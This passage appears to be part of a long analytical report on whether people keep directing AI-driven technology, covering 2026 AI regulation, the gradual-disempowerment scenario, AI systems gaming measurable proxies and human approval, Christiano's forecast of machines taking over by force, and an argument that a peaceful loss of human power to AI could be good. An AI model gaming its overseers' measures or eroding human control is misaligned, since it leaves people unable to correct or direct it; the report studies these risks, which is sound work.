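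People can also create the missing substitute. Drago's example is renewable energy, which could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors had supported it for years. Differential technological development means encouraging safer technologies to arrive before or instead of dangerous ones. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) uses missile defence to illustrate why the order matters. It makes a great difference whether an effective defence exists before many countries have long-range missiles.

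A superintelligence could make this kind of steering much easier by designing cheap substitutes for technologies that a society wants to refuse. The chemicals that replaced CFCs included powerful greenhouse gases, which countries agreed in 2016 to phase down as well. With a superintelligence, a government could have asked for a refrigerant that harmed neither the ozone layer nor the climate, and might have had one within weeks.

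But some dangerous technologies may have no safe substitute. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that "For progress there is no cure". Superintelligence could also increase the number of producers. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, which makes these companies easier to regulate, as chemical companies were. But once a design exists as a file, it can spread as PGP did. Physical products still need factories and materials, so governments would have a better chance of stopping a banned battery than a banned program.

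### Decisions and proposals of 2026

In 2026 governments and AI companies proposed many ways to restrict AI, but few had legal force by early December.

| Measure | What people could decide with it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| California's freeway ban | Whether Waymo's driverless cars may use freeways | Binding |
| US export controls | Whether a company may keep offering a model | Binding when the government uses them |
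| White House accord | How companies supervise their own work | Voluntary |
| Senate draft bill | Whether to block an unsafe model | None unless it passes |
| Amodei's outline | Whether training or release may go ahead, and how fast AI advances | None |
| OpenAI's capability limits | When AI may move further beyond human ability | None |
| Manchester Compact | Which principles countries will share | None |
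| EU human-oversight rule | Whether to override or stop a high-risk system | Enacted in 2024, with a delayed start |

California made the simplest refusal on 11 November, when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the cars kept running on city streets. The case met all three conditions for refusal: there was one operator, the mistakes happened in public, and passengers could take another route or a car with a human driver.

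The objection is that the ban may cause more injuries than it prevents. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. However, an average over all roads doesn't show how the cars handle a closed freeway, and officials may reasonably want that problem fixed first.

The US government has controlled some AI models directly. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *Lawfare* (October 2026) nevertheless called the result a licensing system in practice. *The Information* reported in November that the administration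 was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials can therefore stop a model for reasons the public can't easily judge.

The White House took a softer approach in September. Six AI companies agreed with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

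*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill that would require AI companies to take reasonable care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws, which would take away some of the states' power to refuse the technology.

The usefulness of a power to halt a technology depends on the threshold for using it. In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill. Under the draft, a judge in Washington could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten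 over $1 billion*, 2026). Critics said it would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026).

The word "imminent" may matter more than the number of deaths. CFCs threatened far more than 50 people, but in 1974 the harm was decades away. An AI that designed an equally slow-acting chemical could pass this test, even though people would later wish they had refused the chemical.

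Amodei's November outline goes further than that draft. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that it would let the government block training and internal use, as well as public releases, if they posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The outline also includes the waiting period described earlier and limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

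Amodei opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The suspicion is reasonable when a company proposes its own regulation, but commercial interest alone would be an unusual reason for Anthropic to want regulation that could block its internal training.

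On the same day as Amodei's proposal, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit. They argued that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This argument is a stronger reason for limits than the fear of a hostile machine, because it applies even to an AI that does what its makers intended.

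It is hard to measure how far ahead an AI is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could then make its AI better at designing technology while barely changing the AI's official score.

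On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British AI law, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Companies are free to ignore those principles for now.

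Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

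Even in full force, Article 14 would do little to help people direct research. It covers uses such as hiring, lending and policing, where someone decides about one person at a time. The Act exempts AI systems, and their output, if they are developed and used solely for scientific research. The law would therefore give nobody the right to overrule such a system about which battery materials to investigate, as a recruiter could overrule an AI about a job applicant.

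### Which people decide

If any of these measures works, it will give some people more control, but not necessarily the people who live with the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes how the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. Their managers could plausibly have steered the pace of AI that day, but nobody else had voted on it, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) shows that the industry itself was divided. A few companies choosing for everyone is human control only in a narrow sense.

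Obedient AI would not fix this, because it serves whoever sets its objective. Nielsen argues that the main danger is how much power a superintelligence gives itself or its user. Amodei partly accepts this objection, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, since a single company that defects could put the public at risk.

Employees have some influence too. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Drago also sees scarce talent as a way to redirect AI, and mentions a researcher who refused an offer of about a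 billion dollars from Meta.

Scientists can influence which technologies are developed because companies need them to do the research. The refusal to clone people or edit embryos also depended partly on scientists who would not do the work and condemned those who did. If a superintelligence can do the research, a company or government no longer needs their cooperation. Scientists have in practice had a veto whenever too few of them were willing to work on a technology, but no law gives them one, so its loss would be easy to miss.

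Owners can replace managers who slow down too much or too little. The White House accord gives owners an indirect role by relying on company boards, which shareholders usually elect. But shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, so this route favours people with money. Many people affected by a technology own no shares in the company behind it.

Governments can act for a wider public, and elections give that public some influence. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy whom Stanton interviewed, said that voters in the 2026 midterm elections had signaled that they were unhappy about AI. The Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, have promised legislation. But President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the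 veto as a reason for Congress to settle for light regulation.

What happens without an agreement matters here, as it did for voters who had to accept a budget or do without. If Congress and the president can't agree on rules, companies can generally continue, so those who want fewer rules have the stronger position. In California, by contrast, driverless cars can't carry passengers until the company persuades state officials to grant a permit.

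## How people could come to use results without directing them

A state can keep its legal power to refuse permits long after its officials have stopped using that power. Several writers have described how people might lose control of technology in this way, without a coup, a revolt by machines or a law that takes away anyone's vote. The process takes its usual name from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

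### A drift in five steps

Suppose the company that runs a country's electricity grid asks a superintelligent AI for improvements, such as new cables, batteries and control software. The company's engineers approve or refuse each proposal.

In the first year, the engineers refuse 20 of the AI's 100 proposals and are right to refuse 15 of them. Five years later, only one proposal in 100 has a serious flaw. If the engineers still refused 20 of every 100, they would be wrong at least 19 times.

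Refusing proposals has become costly. If a good proposal is worth $5 million, those 19 mistaken refusals lose $95 million, and someone has to explain the loss to the board. So the engineers cut back to one or two refusals a year. This is sensible, and from outside it looks much like the high rates at which people already approve coding agents' actions.

The company no longer needs many people who can design a network, so it stops training them. If 5% of its engineers retire each year, half will have gone after about 14 years, and the rest will be out of practice. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this can start before an AI is any good at the job, because neither students nor employers want to invest in a skill they expect machines to take over. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks the most likely dangerous future is one in which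 very few humans understand the most important fields.

Meanwhile, the AI's software has begun to balance ten million home batteries from second to second. The company has closed its old control room, and no other program can do the work. Switching the software off would black out the country, and the engineers would accept almost any proposal rather than do that.

Eventually, approval becomes a formality. The board still votes every quarter and can legally say no, but nobody at the meeting can judge the proposals or wants to risk a blackout.

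This could happen without anyone being foolish, and electricity could get cheaper and more reliable throughout. Some of the steps are harder to undo than others. The engineers could start refusing proposals again tomorrow, but training their successors might take ten years and would require someone who still knows enough to teach them. People could therefore drift into this position much faster than they could get out of it.

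Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar chain, in which people hand over authority, lose meaningful influence, and then lose any realistic way to get it back. They insist that each link needs its own evidence, and that showing people delegate authority does not show that the rest will follow. If each of the five steps at the grid company had an 80% chance of following the ones before it, the chance of all five happening would be about 33%.

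People may misjudge dependence more easily than any other step. Modern countries already depend on electricity so heavily that a long blackout would kill people, yet they still choose how to generate it. They can choose because several kinds of power station would work and enough engineers understand them. The grid company got into trouble when it no longer had a replacement for its AI system, and a second system from another supplier might have prevented that.

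### The passage that Bill Joy quoted

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought an early version of the scenario to a wide audience. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted a passage that he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage's author expected people to "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they had to accept whatever the machines decided. This would happen without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it.

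The argument is that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines would make better ones, until the decisions needed to keep society running were too complex for humans. By then, turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

The author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. One bomb gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but felt he had to confront the argument because he saw some merit in it.

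Kaczynski also considered a future in which humans keep control of the machines. Ordinary people might then control their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite would control the large systems and would no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else. A kinder one might meet their physical needs, give them hobbies and "treat" anyone who became dissatisfied. He thought people living this way might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals.

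In that second future, the machines do exactly what their owners want, and most people still have no say over technology.

Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a well-known computer designer, and asked about Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This is probably true of many technologies, and a drift into using results without directing them would feel the same way to the people involved.

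### Why institutions serve people

Kaczynski explained why people might delegate decisions, but said little about why companies and governments would let those people lose influence as a result. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain this. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well partly because people deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people in order to work. The importance of this need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

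In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which they earn largely by doing work that companies need. If AI does the work instead, people's share of spending will fall unless they get an income some other way.

People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose an economy of 100 units, in which households spend 70, grows to 1,000 units, in which they spend 200. Households are nearly three times as rich, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 20%. Inventors who used to work mainly on products for homes would work mainly on those for data centres and AI-run businesses. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and warn that growth could hide it. In a worse case, AI-run businesses outbid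 people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a government can order. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. This evidence is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found its large oil reserves and has remained one. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete hard for their votes. So political rights can outlast economic usefulness, at least where most other people still work.

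Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep such a belief spreading without those communities. These systems could also influence what people want from technology.

Pressure in one of these systems can spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Trying to repair one system can also weaken another. If wages collapse, for example, the government might tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but the government would no longer need its citizens' taxes, so it could anger them without risking its revenue. Citizens would also depend on the government's payments,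 which they might lose if they angered it.

All of this could happen even if every AI involved followed its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each AI with its developer's intentions will not be enough to prevent it. They propose some partial measures but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### When the measure replaces the goal

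*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes another way institutions could stop serving people. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that someone can measure. Many things people care about are hard to measure, so they use substitutes. Police who want to prevent crime may count reported crimes, and a government that wants people to live well may ask them how satisfied they are.

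Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report 800 of them. A good prevention programme would cut burglaries by 10%, so reports would fall to 720. A long, confusing online reporting form would prevent no burglaries, but if it cut the share reported from 80% to 50%, reports would fall to 500. An AI that searches for the lowest number of reports will choose the form.

A town would probably notice and start to survey its residents instead. Christiano expects such fixes to work for a while. Eventually the systems become so complex that people need AI to fix the measures, and they have to judge those fixes by something measurable too. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people really are getting richer, and well-informed observers disagree about whether things are going well.

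Human approval is also a measurable goal. If a company trains its AI on whether a ministry accepts the AI's designs, the AI may learn to produce designs the ministry tends to accept, whether or not the ministry would want them if it understood them. The approval rate would then rise even if the designs were no better.

Institutions may care less about their measures than this scenario suggests. Politicians often reject policies that economists expect to raise national income, because the policies are unpopular. AI could also make neglected goals easier to measure, for example by interviewing every resident about crime. But a company or agency whose funding depends on a number has a strong reason to raise it, and a more capable AI would find more ways to do so.

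### Two firms and a human review

Competition could push companies to drop human oversight even if their managers want to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind companies that give AI more control. A simple game shows how this could happen.

Two firms use AI to design products, and each must decide whether to have people review the designs before production. Review catches some expensive mistakes but takes time. The table gives firm A's payoff first and firm B's second.

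| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops review | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps review, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops review, A gets 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop review and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

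Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any firm that drops review:

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A drops review | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each firm now does better by keeping review, whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other firm keeps review, and 1 instead of 0 if the other firm drops it. Both firms therefore keep review and get 3 each, so the penalty leaves them both better off even though neither incurs it.

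Any penalty above 1 would have this effect, but only if firms expect it to be enforced. If inspectors catch a firm that drops review less than half the time, the expected penalty from a fine of 2 is less than 1, and the firms go back to dropping review. Better AI could also make the penalty too small by raising the gain from dropping review. If the only firm to drop review got 6 instead of 4, the penalty would have to exceed 3.

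The firms might manage without a regulator if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each keeps review until the other drops it, then drops it for good. A firm that drops review first gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year, so it comes out behind unless it cares less than half as much about each year as about the one before. But this works only if each firm can see whether the other is still doing review, and a review that has become a formality may look the same from outside as a real one.

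The game also assumes that the firms suffer when both drop review. If the mistakes harmed their customers instead, the firms might get 5 each without review and would have no reason to want a penalty. The public would then have to demand one. Competing countries have a further problem, because no regulator has authority over them.

### HAWK

In July 2026, the cryptographers who designed HAWK had to decide what to do about an AI's discovery, and they had few good options. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets computers check that a message or website is genuine. NIST, the US standards agency, wants new schemes that will stay secure against quantum computers. HAWK was one of 40 candidates in 2023 and one of the nine left in May 2026. It was fast, and its signatures took up only 555 bytes.

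Earlier work had shown that the cryptographic scheme HAWK would be easier to attack if its mathematics contained a certain kind of hidden symmetry, but nobody had found one. Anthropic reported on 28 July that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found such a symmetry. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The researcher who managed the work was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

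The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, so they had more than a day to consider it. NIST records the withdrawal as the submission team's own decision.

The attack had not made HAWK breakable in practice. Anthropic estimated that the work needed to break the smaller of the two proposed versions fell from 2^150 steps to 2^108 (The Hacker News, 2026). A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need about ten million years. The designers could therefore have kept HAWK as it was and claimed less security for it, or made it larger. The larger proposed version gives a rough idea of the effect, since its signatures take up 1,221 bytes and signing takes about twice as long as with the smaller one. But according to the HAWK website, simple repairs such as doubling the parameters would leave the scheme uncompetitive with similar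 ones, some of which are already standards.

So people made the decision, and nobody overruled them, but they had few options. They presumably wanted HAWK to succeed, but wanting it made almost no difference to the result.

The case is weaker evidence that people are losing control than it may seem. The flaw was a mathematical fact, so HAWK was never as secure as its designers hoped. NIST holds its contests partly so that outsiders will find flaws. An attack that took an hour on a laptop broke an earlier candidate, SIKE. People also chose what the AI would attack. The model stopped working on AES, a widely used cipher, because it judged progress impossible. A researcher told it to keep going, and it found a faster attack on a weakened version.

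The HAWK case is more worrying as a sign of who can keep up with AI. In June, the cryptographer Cong Ling and three colleagues published their own attack on HAWK. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) recounts how, ten days later, Saarinen used AI to show that the attack did not work as they had hoped. After the withdrawal, Ling wrote that AI had outpaced the group both times.

Saarinen also expects AI to help design and prove the defences, and thinks some of these proofs may be "basically beyond human comprehension" but still necessary. After breaking schemes that people designed, AI would then have supplied replacements that people could use but not repair. Cryptographers would have lost first their skills and then their alternatives, which are the middle steps of the drift. This has not happened so far. HAWK was never in use, and the attack does not affect the other candidates.

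### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out the people who would resist. The scenarios describe many feedbacks that speed up the loss of control and none that slow it down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

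Jedlička imagines a conflict between a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI and "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence. It could begin before superintelligence arrives, because people act on what they expect. Jedlička calls it a "social singularity" when people respond to an expected superintelligence strongly enough to redirect AI development or even prevent the superintelligence. Countries may also respond so differently that there is no single worldwide drift.

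This challenges the steps in which refusals become rare and pressure spreads unopposed. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička thinks they discuss revolt too briefly.

Both accounts could be right at different times. Strikes and mutinies work while employers need workers and governments need soldiers. Resistance would therefore be most effective before institutions can do without people, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see.

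People can also resist a technology without steering it. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacks. A crowd that burns down a battery factory changes the outcome but does not get a safer battery. To steer the technology, people would have to turn their anger into a demand that someone then met.

### Whether obedient AI would keep people in charge

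Others expect owners and voters to stay in control as long as AI does what they ask. Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, made a version of this argument in the comments on Christiano's 2019 post. Shulman thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as social media that manipulates people for clicks. If they had already lost the power to do this, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Shulman therefore doubted that people could keep partial control for long.

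Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), had explained in the same discussion that the scenario describes what happens if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what people want. Christiano's median forecast was that they would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, the drift might last only about a year before machines took over by force. So Christiano saw the drift mainly as the last period in which people could still act.

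Obedient AI would thus prevent much of what Christiano describes, but less of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the AI systems in their account may all be obedient. The two competing firms could each own a perfectly obedient AI and still end up with 2 instead of 3. Their AI systems could help them negotiate and monitor an agreement to keep review. This is a good reason to take Shulman's optimism seriously, but someone would still have to want the agreement and enforce it.

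"Owners and voters" also covers two different groups. Owners could keep full control of obedient AI while everyone else lost control of it, as in Kaczynski's future with a tiny elite. Voters could use the state to tax and regulate the owners, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that the state will need its voters less and less. The reply depends on whether voters can still control the state through elections when most of them no longer produce much of what it needs.

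### Observations that would separate these views

The replies make different predictions from the drift scenario, and people could check some of them well before the last step.

| Step in the drift | Who disputes it | Evidence for the drift | Evidence for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals become rare | Jedlička | Refusals rise after an accident but soon fall back | Refusals stay high until the designs change |
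| Pressure spreads unopposed | Jedlička | Countries with different rules soon end up with the same technologies | Their technologies stay different |
| Institutions cannot replace their AI | Those who rely on obedient AI | Owners want a change but cannot afford the disruption | Owners switch systems and the work goes on |
| Institutions stop needing people | Those who rely on obedient AI | Rights shrink as governments come to live on AI profits | Voters keep their rights and change what AI works on |

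Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mainly makes, and the amount AI spends without supervision. These figures would measure how much people had delegated, but people would have to try taking control back to find out whether they could. The grid company, for example, could run the country's grid on a different system for one weekend a year, so that it would discover any problems while it still had engineers who could fix them.

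Waiting to see whether people protest would reveal much less. Jedlička allows that society might follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest suddenly breaks out, and Kulveit and colleagues expect prosperity to hide the loss of influence, so a calm and prosperous decade would be compatible with both accounts.

A change of government would show more clearly whether people still direct the research. Suppose a party wins an election by promising batteries that cannot burn, even if they cost more. If AI-run laboratories turn to fire safety within a year or two, voters still influence what gets studied. If the new ministers sign the same approvals as the old ones and the laboratories keep looking for the cheapest cell, people have largely stopped directing the research, even if every AI involved is obedient.

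## Whether losing the direction would matter if the results were good

Suppose voters can no longer redirect the laboratories, but the AI is reliable, its products are excellent and safe, and people live longer and more comfortably than ever. Philosophers disagree about whether these people would have lost anything important.

Even someone who cares only about results would count it as a loss if the AI kept serving people's old wants after they changed their minds. It is harder to say what would be missing if the AI noticed each change and adjusted what it made, so that people got what they wanted without deciding anything.

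### Three reasons to keep people in charge of science

Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human scientists. They would still keep research under human leadership, for three reasons.

The first is that understanding is valuable in itself. Someone who grasps why a vaccine works has achieved something beyond knowing that it does.

The second is that people who understand a technology can anticipate, diagnose and correct its failures. Walker (2025) points out in *The Death Of The Scientist* that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins but does not explain the physics of how they fold. It works well for proteins built from the roughly 20 amino acids that life on Earth uses. To predict the shapes of proteins made from the hundreds of amino acids found in meteorites, it would need data that nobody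 has. A chemist who understood folding would be more likely to know where the predictions stop working.

The third reason is collective self-determination. A society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they can't contest or correct what they don't understand.

A reliable AI weakens only one of these three reasons. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people would have less need to catch an AI's errors if they could verify that it was aligned.

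The case for people directing science rests mostly on self-determination, because the value of understanding is a stronger reason to learn science than to direct it. Students can understand evolution without having discovered it, and an AI that made discoveries and taught them well could leave people understanding more than they do now.

### The test applied to a vaccine and a research budget

Heidari and Mohseni turn these reasons into a two-part test for delegating research to AI. The first part, human understanding, lets scientists delegate a task only if their community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keep the skills to do so. The second, human direction, requires that people decide which questions matter and what findings mean, and that they be accountable for those judgements.

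Suppose an AI designs a vaccine against a new virus. Under the first part, the AI could recheck the trial data, but researchers would have to interpret the results themselves and be able to defend their conclusions without its help. If nobody could explain how the vaccine worked, it would count only as verified.

Under the second part of the test, the AI could propose thousands of candidates, but a named researcher would choose which to pursue and answer for that choice. This part also applies when the AI offers two versions of the finished vaccine, one that prevents 95% of infections but gives a third of people two days of fever, and another that prevents 88% and has no side effects. Better data would not settle which to use, so the public or its representatives should choose. In an extreme emergency, Heidari and Mohseni would let a society suspend the first part, but not the second. The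 AI could do all the research alone, but people would still decide which version to use and who should get it first.

A national research programme depends much more on the second part. Suppose a government has $10 billion a year to spend, and an AI recommends $6 billion for ageing, $3 billion for energy and $1 billion for everything else. The AI may survey the public, draft rival budgets and forecast their effects, but accountable people would set the standards for judging its proposals, give reasons for the budget they adopted and keep real authority to reject its recommendation.

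Heidari and Mohseni would reserve full deliberation for important decisions, as legislatures do. A parliament could decide how to split funding between ageing and energy research, and delegate most other decisions instead of debating every grant. They also want funders to keep a wide range of questions open, because studies have linked the use of AI with a narrower range of research topics. If every ministry and university consulted the same system, the country could end up with a narrow research programme even if each recommendation was sensible.

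### Five objections

**Delaying cures would mean more deaths.** In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and expects that superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. If cures would prevent half of these deaths, a one-month delay caused by human direction would lead to about 2.6 million more deaths.

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 with the medicine superintelligence could develop. Launching it then raises their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. When the risk is low, as it would be with a reliable AI, it is generally best in his model to launch as soon as possible. But he deliberately counts only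 the length and quality of existing people's lives, so the calculation doesn't include any value in humans directing technology themselves.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that patients can receive a treatment while scientists are still working out why it works. This answers much of the objection, but they concede that money spent explaining a successful treatment can't be spent finding another. Deliberation also causes delay, which their emergency exception does not eliminate. The delay may do little harm when the decision is about an annual budget, since laboratories can continue their existing work during the debate, but a month of debate could do great harm in a fast-moving epidemic.

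**People already depend on experts they cannot check.** Few patients can check a cardiologist's reasoning. Heidari and Mohseni answer that the cardiologist still understands it, and that others can question the cardiologist and hold them responsible. If no human understands an AI's result, nobody can be questioned or held responsible in this way. They concede that reliability may be enough for knowledge, so a patient who only wants to know whether a vaccine works may lose nothing by trusting the AI. Their reply is stronger for a government, which must also weigh criticism of the vaccine.

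**Understanding is always being lost.** Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when scientists stopped doing such work, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and teachers. AI can take over a task without anyone keeping that understanding, and it can also take over the checking. The difference is real, but they accept that some loss is normal. Their principle identifies which losses to worry about but doesn't set a limit on how much loss is acceptable.

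**AI could count as a member of the scientific community.** If so, the community would understand a result even if only its AI members did. Heidari and Mohseni answer that science serves human ends, and that understanding serves those ends only when people have it. They add that today's AI systems stake no reputation on their claims. But communities have changed their membership before, and they concede that it would be hard to exclude an AI that could answer for its work. The wider community would then have to decide how to share direction with that AI. The appeal to human ends will not persuade someone who thinks AI systems may have ends of their own that matter, a possibility Heidari and Mohseni set aside.

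Heidari and Mohseni argue that people form their values partly by deliberating, in reply to the objection that a perfect AI would know those values. Even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because a government's authority comes from citizens choosing it. They concede that scientists and funders now choose most research questions with little input from the people affected, and that AI could help correct this.

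The election analogy only partly applies to research, since the public never voted for antibiotics and nobody thinks less of them for it. The point about forming values is stronger. Perry (2023), in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, similarly objects that plans for aligned AI treat human values as more stable than they are. An AI that served British voters in 1750 might have made sugar plantations more productive. Over the following decades, enslaved people revolted, campaigners organised boycotts and many voters changed their minds. In 1833, Parliament passed a law to abolish slavery in most of the empire.

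A perfect AI might have predicted this and ended slavery at once. British voters would have got abolition without coming to believe in it, but enslaved people would have been free more than 80 years sooner. Few people would think the voters' deliberation justified the delay.

### The view that only results matter

Arneson (2004), in *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, defends the principle behind that judgement. He supports democracy, but he thinks a person has a moral right to political power only to the extent that granting it has the best consequences overall. In his view, citizens are no more entitled to power by birth than nobles are. On this principle, if an AI directed research with better results than voters did, voters would have no independent claim to direct it.

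There is plenty of historical support for this view. American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, although doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and drivers in at least one country could still buy leaded petrol until 2021. Heidari and Mohseni admit that human judgement can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests. Most people have also never had much say in research. If an AI took over research, a patient with a neglected disease would lose very little influence and might get a cure.

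Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, went further in an online reply to Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025, arguing that a peaceful loss of human power could be good. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, but many stayed comfortable and most other people became better off. AI systems might also have interests that deserve moral weight, so a flourishing AI civilisation could be good even if people had relatively little power in it.

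Ian Turner asked what people could offer such AI systems in trade. Barnett answered that people could live off what they own, as retirees do, and that the law could protect them, as it protects individuals from everyone else today. Turner doubted that the law would bind superintelligent AI, and expected it to end up owning nearly everything if it invested better than people. If each side started with half the world's capital, and people's half grew by 5% a year while the AI's grew by 10%, people would be about 11 times richer after 50 years but would own only 9% of the total.

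Turner's objections challenge the assumption that results would stay good. They do not show that people would lose anything if results did stay good.

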